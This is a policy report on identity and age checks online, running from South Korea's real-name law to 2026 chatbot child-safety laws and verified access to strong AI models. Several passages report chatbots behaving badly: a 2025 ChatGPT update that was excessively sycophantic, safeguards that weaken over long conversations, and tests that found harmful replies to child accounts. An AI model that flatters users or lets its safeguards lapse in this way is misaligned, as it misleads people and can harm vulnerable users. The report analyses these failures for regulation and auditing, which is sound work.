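South Korea tried linking online comments to legal identities to make people more polite. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who posted, and in 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000. The change raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153, according to Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. Sites verified people by their resident registration number, which every citizen has. Most sites still displayed only a nickname, but they could now tell the police who was behind it.

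South Korea's law requiring real names online had support from both main parties. Several celebrities had killed themselves, and many people blamed malicious comments for the deaths, according to Lee (2012), *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

Cho and Kim tested whether the law reduced abuse by collecting posts from two political forums. One displayed nicknames. The other, run by a newspaper, already displayed real names, so the law should have changed little there. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law, and did the same for the previous year:

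| Share of posts with swear words | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% | −1.45 |
| Nickname forum, same period of 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% | +0.73 |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% | +0.05 |
| Real-name forum, same period of 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% | −1.71 |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 2.18 points relative to the year before:

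−1.45 − 0.73 = −2.18

Cho and Kim concluded that the law had reduced abuse there to some extent. But the same subtraction gives an increase of 1.76 points for the real-name forum, where the law should have had almost no effect. That forum was smaller, so its figures probably fluctuate more, but the increase is still a reason to be cautious about the first result.

The study also gives little sign that individual users reformed. Of the people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.7% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% for the same months of 2006. This may be because most large sites already verified identities at sign-up. Existing members did not have to do anything new, and the main change may have been that they were more aware that the site could identify them.

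A study by the government's own regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, an even smaller effect, according to Poynter (2012). The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective* gives their share of all messages as 13.9%, so the drop was presumably from 13.9% to 13.0%.

The evidence on participation is mixed. In the first three weeks, daily posts on the nickname forum fell 16%, from 462 to 388, while the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months both numbers rose sharply, probably because of the presidential election that December. Some users apparently left. Of those who had posted in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the following month, compared with 37% a year earlier. New users more than replaced them, but post counts don't measure whether anyone had begun withholding opinions.

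The link to a legal identity had serious consequences for one blogger, whose case Caragliano discusses in *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Writing as "Minerva", he became famous for gloomy economic forecasts. Prosecutors had him arrested in January 2009 for spreading false information, and a court acquitted him that April.

In July 2011 hackers stole names, phone numbers, email addresses and other details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two sites owned by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people. Index on Censorship (2011) reported that within weeks the government was planning to scrap the real-name system. Inside Privacy argued that the law had made the breach worse. The law did give sites a reason to keep identity data, but it was not solely responsible, because many large sites had collected registration numbers before 2007.

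The Constitutional Court ended the system on August 23, 2012, before the government did. Its eight judges ruled unanimously that the law violated users' freedom of expression and their right to control their personal information, as well as the websites' free speech. According to CYRILLA's *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the judges accepted that preventing illegal posts was a legitimate aim. But they found that the state could pursue it in less restrictive ways, and that the law burdened a huge number of people to catch a few. They also saw no proof that libel had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites, which the law did not reach.

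The ruling didn't end all identity checks or the handing over of user data. The same day, the court dismissed a challenge to a separate provision on giving user information to investigators, according to *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean civic group PSPD. In 2021 the court ruled against real-name checks on news sites during election campaigns. But a year later it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

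### Self-censorship in China

Self-censorship is harder to measure than abuse because researchers have to detect posts that people decided not to write. In China, they also have to distinguish those from posts that censors deleted.

The closest study of a real-name rule concerns Weibo. Beijing's city government told Weibo and its competitors to verify users' identities by March 16, 2012. King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau of the University of Hong Kong collected 111 million posts from the first half of that year. Their analysis suggested the policy might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

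The cautious wording is appropriate because Weibo enforced the rule unevenly and there was no comparable group of users it didn't cover. Users also had other reasons to become more careful that spring, which was unusually tense because a senior politician, Bo Xilai, had just fallen from power. Two weeks after the deadline, Weibo suspended all comments for three days.

A later study has a cleaner design but tests a different kind of exposure. On April 28, 2022, Weibo suddenly began displaying each user's location, by province for people in China and by country for those abroad. Leo Yang Yang and Yiqing Xu compared comments on 165 leading government and media accounts before and after the change. Users abroad, the apparent target, commented as much as before. Users in China commented less on events in other provinces, and critical comments fell the most. Replies insulting people for where they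 came from also increased, so commenters may have been avoiding abuse from other users as much as trouble with the authorities.

The location study is good evidence that people speak less freely when they become more exposed. It doesn't show how much a hidden identity check changes what they say, because by 2022 the state could already trace most accounts through phone numbers. Real-name registration plausibly affects speech in China, but the effect is still largely unmeasured.

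### How to prove "over 18" and nothing else

An age check doesn't have to give the website a name or even a birth date. The European Commission's age-verification app separates the organization that knows who the user is from the site that needs to know the user's age:

1. The user proves their age once to an issuer, for example with a national electronic identity or a passport. The issuer learns who the user is.
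2. The phone creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key in protected hardware and sends the public key to the issuer.
3. The issuer digitally signs a short credential that contains "over 18" and the phone's public key, but no name or birth date.
4. When the user visits an adult site, the site sends the phone a random number.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs that number with its private key and returns it with the credential.
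6. The site checks that a trusted issuer signed the credential and that the phone holds the matching private key. It then lets the user in.

The site doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which site the user visited. The random number prevents anyone from recording a successful proof and replaying it later.

Each credential has a unique signature and public key, so if a user showed the same one to two sites, the sites could still compare records and discover that they had the same visitor. To prevent this, the app collects a batch of credentials, each with its own key, and uses each one only once.

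Single-use credentials don't protect the user if the issuer and a site work together. The issuer could keep a copy of every credential it signed, along with the recipient's name, and the site could supply the one it was shown. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a valid signature on the statement "over 18" without revealing the signature, so the issuer has nothing to match. The Commission planned to add zero-knowledge proofs to the app later.

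Neither method hides anything else the site can see. The site still receives the user's IP address, and someone who logs in with their usual email address has already identified themselves.

The Commission released the first version of the app in July 2025, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it. In April 2026 the Commission announced that the app was technically ready. It is a free design that governments and companies can adapt, so people's access depends on what their country offers. EU governments must also provide a broader digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the Commission designed the app to be compatible with it. Websites can use another method instead of the app if it works equally well.

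### The better the privacy, the easier the lending

If a proof of age reveals nothing about its holder, a site can't tell when the wrong person is using it. Suppose a 19-year-old uses the app to let 40 younger teenagers into adult sites. If all the 19-year-old's proofs carried the same code, as in China's game system, someone could notice that one person had apparently logged in from 40 devices in an evening. But when the proofs can't be linked, the logins look like those of 40 unrelated adults.

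Designers can make lending harder, but each remedy has limits:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What still gets through | Cost to privacy or convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key locked in the phone | Copying a credential to other phones | Handing over the phone, or answering requests for someone else | Little, but the user needs a suitable phone |
| Fingerprint or face unlock for each proof | A child using a parent's unlocked phone | A willing adult, or a child whose fingerprint is on the phone | Little, if the check stays on the phone |
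| Bluetooth check that the phone is near the computer | Sending a login code to an adult elsewhere | An adult in the same room | Little |
| Cap on the number of proofs | Selling proofs on a large scale | Lending to a few friends | Heavy users run out or must ask for more |
| A separate pseudonym for each site | Opening hundreds of accounts on one site | One account on each of many sites | The site can link all of that person's visits |
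| Live comparison with a photo of the holder | Lending to someone who looks different | A willing adult who faces the camera | Someone must process a face at every check |

Checking that the phone is near the computer matters most for preventing a market in borrowed proofs of age. Many sites let a user on a computer prove their age by scanning a code with a phone. Without a proximity check, a teenager could send a picture of that code to a seller in another city, who would complete the proof on their own phone. The phone's protected hardware wouldn't prevent this, because the key would never leave the seller's phone.

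A monthly cap on proofs of age limits how many each adult can sell, and it does so without identifying anyone. If each adult gets 30 proofs a month and uses ten, a dishonest one has 20 to sell, and a thousand sellers could supply 20,000 a month. That is far fewer than they could sell without a cap, but the cap wouldn't stop a parent or older brother from helping a child, which takes only one spare proof. Lowering the cap to ten would eliminate the spare proofs, but it would also lock adults who need more than ten out of some sites.

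Pseudonyms are more useful on social media than on pornography sites. The user's phone can calculate a pseudonym from the site's name and a secret stored on the phone, so the user has the same pseudonym on every visit to a site and a different one elsewhere. A social network could limit each pseudonym to one or two accounts. A free pornography site usually has no accounts to limit, and pseudonyms would give it a record of each person's repeat visits that it didn't have before.

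The choice of check should depend on which kind of evasion does the most damage. Large-scale selling could make a check useless, and a cap with a proximity check would hinder it with little loss of privacy. Lending within a family is much harder to stop, and it continues even in China, where the state can see when each player logs on. Identifying every user at every visit would remove most of the privacy and still miss a parent who helps a child.

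### How courts weigh the burden

Courts usually accept that protecting children is a legitimate aim, but they differ on how hard a government must look for a less intrusive way to do it.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use a digital identity, a government document, or data such as mortgage and employment records. The law forbids sites and the companies that check ages for them from keeping identifying information, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

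Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them and may therefore require proof of age, as it does for alcohol. Adults have a right to see the material but, in the majority's view, not without proving their age. The majority therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. On privacy, the majority noted that websites and their suppliers have an incentive to protect visitors' data, and that viewers' embarrassment at being identified had never exempted the pornography industry from regulation.

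Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the law directly burdened adults' access to lawful speech because of that speech's content. She would have applied strict scrutiny, as the court had to similar laws in four earlier cases. Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive method would protect children equally well, and Kagan thought the law might pass that test. She rejected the comparison with showing ID in a shop, because a visitor to a website hands over information that someone could record and link to what they watch.

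Under strict scrutiny, a working privacy tool that proves someone is over 18 could become an argument against any law that made people upload documents, because the state would have to explain why it rejected the less intrusive method. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state can usually allow both methods and let companies choose. The dissent seems stronger here, because visitors can't easily verify that a company is obeying a ban on keeping data, and the IDScan breach shows how much a company may keep about people without their realizing it. The majority has a stronger case that asking visitors to declare their age would not be enough.

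The Korean court's test was closer to the *Paxton* dissent's, since the court asked whether the state had less restrictive alternatives. But the Korean law required people to identify themselves before posting online, including in ordinary political discussion, while the Texas law applies to people viewing material that the state may lawfully keep from minors. *Paxton* therefore doesn't settle whether a state can demand proof of age for social media or chatbots, where most of the content is lawful for teenagers as well as adults.

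Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. Ofcom tells services with age checks to comply with this law and to review their suppliers regularly. Regulators can punish a company under these rules for keeping documents it doesn't need, but usually only after someone discovers that it kept them.

### Adults who can't prove their age

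Some adults can't pass an identity check. In a 2023 survey, the University of Maryland and VoteRiders, a group that helps Americans get ID, estimated that nearly 21 million adult US citizens, or about 9%, had no current driver's license. About 2.6 million, just over 1%, had no current government photo ID of any kind.

The methods a law allows determine how many of them it excludes. A site that accepts only driver's licenses turns away the whole 9%. If it also accepts passports and other photo documents, the share falls to about 1%. Facial age estimation can help many of the remaining people, but mostly the older ones. This is because young adults often have to do a second check, which may require the document they don't have.

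Privacy-preserving proofs don't solve this problem, because the issuer still needs evidence of the user's age before it can sign one. They also require a suitable phone. Governments could let people prove their age in person, for example at a post office with someone who knows them to vouch for it, but that would cost more and give dishonest applicants another way to get a false proof.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose, of the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes letting parents mark a child's device with a "child flag". Sites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that user. Unlike California's law, the proposal would not require everyone who sets up a device to declare an age. Adults would not need to show a document, and sites would not collect new personal data. But the flag would protect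 only children whose parents turn it on, and a teenager could avoid it by buying a second-hand phone.

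## Rules that tie a chatbot's behavior to who is using it

A game company can obey China's time limits by logging a child out. The new chatbot laws also require companies to change how their chatbots respond to children who stay logged in. China's chatbot rules have been in force since July 2026. The New York and California laws take effect in January 2027, though most of California's requirements start in July 2027.

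### China's rules for emotional companions

Five Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued interim measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026. The final text covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. It does not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research if they involve no such interaction.

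The December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuous", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that the draft might cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The new word narrows the scope. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat it as the dividing line, so that the rules cover long-term companionship but not a single customer-service chat. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because a student may use the same one for algebra and to talk about a breakup every night for a month. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in a 2026 law article that the measures still define their main concepts poorly.

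A company that runs a covered service has these duties toward minors:

1. When users register, it must require their age and a guardian or emergency contact.
2. It must take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting privacy.
3. When it identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other approved measures, and offer a way to appeal.
4. It may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship. For children under 14, it needs a parent's consent to offer any other covered service.
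5. Minor mode must offer time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The measures don't specify how to check the age a user gives at registration, and they don't create an equivalent of the state identity check for games. If a child enters a false age, the protections depend on whether the company notices.

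Some of the rules apply to all users. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time. (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this reminder as a requirement for users who show signs of dependence, but the text of the rules applies it to all continuous use.) Services also may not encourage suicide or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

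If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Knowing the user's age isn't enough for this, because the company can reach that person only if the user gave a real contact at registration. The rule could also discourage teenagers from mentioning suicidal thoughts if they know a parent will be told.

### What changed from the draft

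| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with human-like AI | Only continuous emotional interaction |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship at any age under 18 | No virtual partners or relatives under 18, and consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Explicit suicidal intent | A human takes over the conversation and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company provides help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
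| After two hours | A pop-up asks the user to pause | A reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Safety warnings and guidance on healthy use |
| New fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026), from the newsletter of the AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes the final version as easier for companies but stricter on child protection. The ban on virtual partners is stricter, but the consent rule is looser, because a 15-year-old no longer needs a parent's permission to use a companion that plays neither a partner nor a relative.

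Human takeover would have been hard to provide on a large scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with ten million weekly users would need staff ready to take over conversations with 15,000 people a week.

The maximum fine, about $30,000, is trivial for a large company and applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop the service. A company must complete a safety assessment before launching a companion app and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that it has done so. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

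The first large effect was on adults as well as children. Quartz (2026) reported that Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in China, and Alibaba's Qwen notified users that they would withdraw the tools for creating personalized companions. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), both withdrew them on July 15, ten days after the notice, and millions of people had built relationships with these companions.

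The measures did not require companies to withdraw the feature for adults, who may still have virtual partners. But a company that kept it would have had to find out which users were under 18, and Doubao has let people register with only a phone number. The company would also have had to show that its characters did not foster dependence in anyone. Withdrawing the feature avoided both problems. The companies' exact reasons are unknown, but the episode suggests that a rule for minors can become a rule for everyone when checking ages costs more than the feature is worth.

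### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on October 28, 2026. The law applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every general-purpose chatbot. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and it exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other topics.

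It lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Claims about the chatbot | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has feelings; deceiving minors about its being a machine; implying a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user; presenting output as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal |
| Emotional engagement | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about the user's emotions; putting engagement ahead of safety; any other imitation of companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
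| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material |

A company may provide these features only if the user is not a known minor and the company has used an approved method to determine that. An adult whose age the company has not checked therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

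The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, objected that an earlier version of the bill contradicted its own definition of a covered minor, which requires actual knowledge of the user's age. The definition does seem to have little effect, because a company that knows nothing about a user still can't provide the features. The law firm Fox Rothschild also reads the law as placing the burden on companies to check users' ages.

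Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, a company may take a user's word about their age only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to prove adulthood, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information it collected, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

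The prohibitions on dangerous content are fairly clear, but others apply to ordinary conversation. Suppose an adult who has not proved their age asks which of two cover letters is better. "I prefer the second one" sounds like a personal opinion, while "The second one is more specific" probably doesn't. The company could train its model to use the second form, though the user would get much the same advice.

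Under the memory rule, a student who told a chatbot on Monday that dyslexia makes long paragraphs difficult might have to explain it again on Tuesday. CCIA (2026) warned that the bill would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring and special-education tools that use emotional engagement, and could push minors toward foreign or underground companions. CCIA represents technology companies and has an interest in weaker rules, and "eliminate" is probably too strong. But the student example suggests that the objection has some basis.

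Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, also criticized the prohibitions, calling them "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" and finding it unclear where normal responsiveness ends (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

### California's choice between checking and restricting

California's legislature had already passed a broader ban in 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, 2025). No company can easily prove that a language model is incapable of producing a particular sentence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing that it could amount to a complete ban for minors.

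Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. Earlier versions would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions, according to CalMatters' record of the amendments. The final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" instead.

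The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. A company has two main options:

- It can determine each user's age and apply the protections only to minors. If it excludes minors entirely, it has to do little more than check ages and publish a description of how it does so.
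- It can apply the protections to all users without checking anyone.

The age check under the first option depends on how the user reaches the chatbot. An app can rely on the age signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require from phones and app stores. In a browser, which may send no signal, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed rules would let the company use facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proofs to do this, but not self-declaration.

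Because nobody has to verify the age behind the signal, a 15-year-old who set up a phone by claiming to be an adult could get the adult chatbot in the app, while the same claim in a browser would not be enough. If most teenagers use the app, most will probably face the weaker check.

From July 2027, a company that lets minors use its chatbot must, by default, turn off notifications and any memory that carries over between conversations. It must also limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, including romantic talk, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and flattery "disproportionate to the context".

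The daily limit covers all the chatbots one company controls, but a child who reaches it can continue with another company's product, as under China's 2019 gaming rule. The text also sets no minimum break between sessions, so a child could presumably start a second hour shortly after the first.

If a company chooses to restrict everyone, those time limits apply to adults too. The company may lift them only when it actually knows that the user is not a child, so an adult who wants a third hour must still establish their age. Restricting everyone could work well for a tool that people use briefly. A companion service for adults would lose much of what it offers, so it would probably check ages instead.

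The law may also leave a temporary gap in protections for minors. It repeals an earlier state law's protections for users known to be minors, including the three-hour break reminder and measures against sexual content. The repeal appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacements do.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered similar rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. In its original form, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age, and bar minors from using AI companions. Every chatbot would also have to disclose at the start of a conversation, and every 30 minutes, that it is not human. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, introduced a month earlier, would instead let minors use companions with a parent's consent, through an account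 linked to the parent's.

Neither approach had become national law when New York acted a year later. LaCasse writes that states are legislating in place of the federal government, and that 12 had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Colorado's law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

### Three ways to decide whom to restrict

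Apart from bans on access, these laws use three designs. China's measures mostly identify minors and then restrict them. New York restricts everyone until they prove they are adults. California lets a company restrict all users without checking their ages.

The earlier example of 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, shows what each design costs. The model there catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Suppose also that when proof is required, 60% of adults complete the check and 10% of minors get past it:

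| Design | Minors who get the adult version | Adults who get the restricted version | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, then restrict | 20 | 45 | An estimate of every user's age |
| Restrict until adulthood is proven | 10 | 360 | Proof of age from adults who want the full version |
| Restrict everyone | 0 | 900 | Nothing |

In this example, requiring proof of age halves the number of minors the rule misses but restricts eight times as many adults. Many of these 360 adults may not mind, because someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets has little reason to prove their age to get flattery. The number would matter more if the restricted version lacked something people needed.

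The designs also give companies different incentives. If a company must restrict only the minors it identifies, it loses users whenever its model gets better at identifying them. A company that needs proof of age before it can offer its most popular features has a reason to ask for it, but also a reason to make the check easy to pass. Both designs need supervision, the first for minors the model misses and the second for weak proof.

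Whether an age check is worthwhile depends on the behavior it restricts. Hardly any adult benefits from a chatbot that encourages suicide, so it makes sense to prohibit that for everyone, as China does. New York's new law lists encouraging suicide alongside flattery and memory, so it stops prohibiting all three once a user proves they are an adult, although other laws may still apply. The case for checking ages is stronger for romantic role-play and long-term memory, because many adults want these features and would lose out if they were restricted for everyone.

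Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection. Dong and Wang criticize the Chinese measures for classifying vulnerable people by a single standard and propose adding mental condition as another. A severely depressed 30-year-old may be in more danger than a contented 17-year-old. But classifying users by mental health would require companies to collect information far more sensitive than a birth date, so it is better to apply crisis protections to everyone.

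### Testing a chatbot as a child

An auditor can test whether a chatbot treats minors differently by holding the same conversations through an account the company treats as a minor's and through an adult account. If both accounts get safe answers, the company may be protecting children well without needing to identify them.

The best-known tests from 2025 used child accounts but were not designed to make that comparison. ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American advocacy groups, had adult researchers talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. This is strong evidence that harmful conversations were easy to find, but it can't be used to estimate what an average child saw, because the researchers chose the characters and topics and the groups themselves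 judged what counted as harmful.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It also repeated its 60 prompts to collect 1,200 responses, and judged 53% of them harmful. The tests took place in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced age prediction, so they provide a baseline but don't measure how ChatGPT's current settings for teenagers perform.

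A new audit would need many conversations, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 2% of conversations. The chance that 50 test conversations contain no violation is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

An auditor would need about 150 conversations without a violation to be 95% confident that the true violation rate was below 2%. Those conversations would cover only one rule, one kind of user and one version of the model. New York has twelve categories, and a company may change its model several times a year.

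California's law relies on independent audits that could miss bad behavior. Companies must commission the first by 2029 and another every two years, or before a major change that they assess as riskier. The auditor examines policies, internal controls and the company's records of testing, but the law doesn't clearly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The public sees only a high-level summary, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

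### Character.AI's simpler rule

Character.AI chose a limit that is much easier to test, a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s that was due to take full effect by November 25, 2025. Until then, the company limited their chat time to two hours a day and planned to reduce that allowance gradually. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as creating videos and stories.

An auditor can test this policy by opening an account as a 15-year-old and checking whether the chat is available, without having to judge whether a character was too affectionate. But teenagers lose any benefit they got from the conversations, and the policy still depends on the company's age check. A 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult gets unrestricted chat, with none of the protections that a version for teenagers might have had.

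Some minors may have moved to a competitor or a parent's account, so the ban alone doesn't show how many stopped talking to chatbots. Character.AI and Google also settled several lawsuits over minors' use of the chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The settlements help explain why a company would prefer a clear ban to a promise about its chatbots' behavior, but they are not evidence that the ban worked.

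### Why flattery is harder to check than a clock

A regulator can use a test account and a clock to check whether a chatbot enforces a one-hour limit. Flattery is harder to check for. "This is excellent" may be honest about one essay and flattery about another, so an auditor has to judge the essay as well as the reply.

A developer's tests can miss sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release.

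An auditor could run a better test by submitting a strong essay and a weak one on the same subject and checking whether the chatbot praises them equally. Another option is to claim that a wrong answer is right and see whether the chatbot gives in. California's wording suits such comparisons because it prohibits only praise that is excessive for the context. New York prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. Even with good tests, somebody has to decide how much praise is too much in a given case, such as when a nervous 12-year-old shares a first poem.

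Emotional dependence is harder still because it develops over time, and a chatbot can contribute to it even when every reply is kind and reasonable. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign people to use it more or less, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

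A regulator enforcing China's ban on inducing dependence will probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as a chatbot that begs users not to leave. China's measures also require services to stop promptly when a user asks to exit. This rule is much more practical because an inspector can test it in a minute.

### What happens in long conversations

Most safety tests are short, but companions are built for conversations that last for weeks. Long conversations are riskier even if the chatbot doesn't get any worse. Suppose each reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation is about 5% in a conversation with 10 replies:

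1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.05

With 200 replies, it is about 63%:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

The risk per reply can also rise as a conversation gets longer, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. The instruction to treat the user as a minor may be a few lines at the beginning, followed by hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has played a devoted friend. Those messages make another reply in the same style more likely. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software may shorten or drop older parts, possibly including the message in which the user mentioned being 14.

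OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. For example, it said, the chatbot might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford tested four leading chatbots with teenage users in mind and reported in November 2025 that the chatbots handled single, explicit messages about self-harm fairly well but missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation.

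Under California's law, a company may provide memory across conversations by default to users aged 16 and 17 only if it has effective controls to keep its safeguards from weakening. The law mentions limits on conversation length as one such control. The one-hour session limit may also help. A usage control can support a behavioral limit by ending a conversation before the safeguards weaken.

But a time limit doesn't fully limit how long a conversation can get. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds save a conversation and continue it later, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. If the software reloads the whole conversation the next day, the time count restarts, even though the model still bases its replies on everything that came before.

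## Identity checks on access to the most capable AI models

The chatbot laws use a person's age to decide how a model should treat them. AI companies have also begun to check people's full identity to decide who may use their strongest models and with how many safeguards. They worry mainly about hacking, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them.

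### What each check unlocks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", which the company does not list, or during routine checks. The user needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Scans and digital IDs are not accepted. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

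OpenAI had introduced a similar check a year earlier for organizations that build products on its models. Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, let one person verify only one account or organization. A customer who fails the check keeps any access they already had, but OpenAI's staff can't overturn the result.

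Both companies apply stricter controls to security work. OpenAI's standard models refuse many requests that could help an attacker. In one example, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. The standard version declined and offered a tool to check whether a system had the flaw, while the version for vetted users built a working demonstration against a test server. OpenAI now calls its vetting program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

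Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the most selective arrangement. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations, which would bring the total to around 200 (9to5Mac, 2026).

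| Check | What it unlocks | What the customer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity verification | Unspecified Claude capabilities | Physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie; an organization also gives its registration details |
| OpenAI's organization verification | Some models, features and products | Business records, physical photo ID or both, and sometimes a selfie |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals of security requests, though not on the newest models | For individuals, proof of identity, a minimum age of 18, a paid plan and a hardware security key; for organizations, a review |
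| Daybreak Red, almost entirely for organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialized security models | A review of the organization and its planned work; the strongest security model needs separate approval |
| Project Glasswing | Claude Mythos, with fewer safeguards than Anthropic's public models | Selection by Anthropic, and security measures that meet its requirements |

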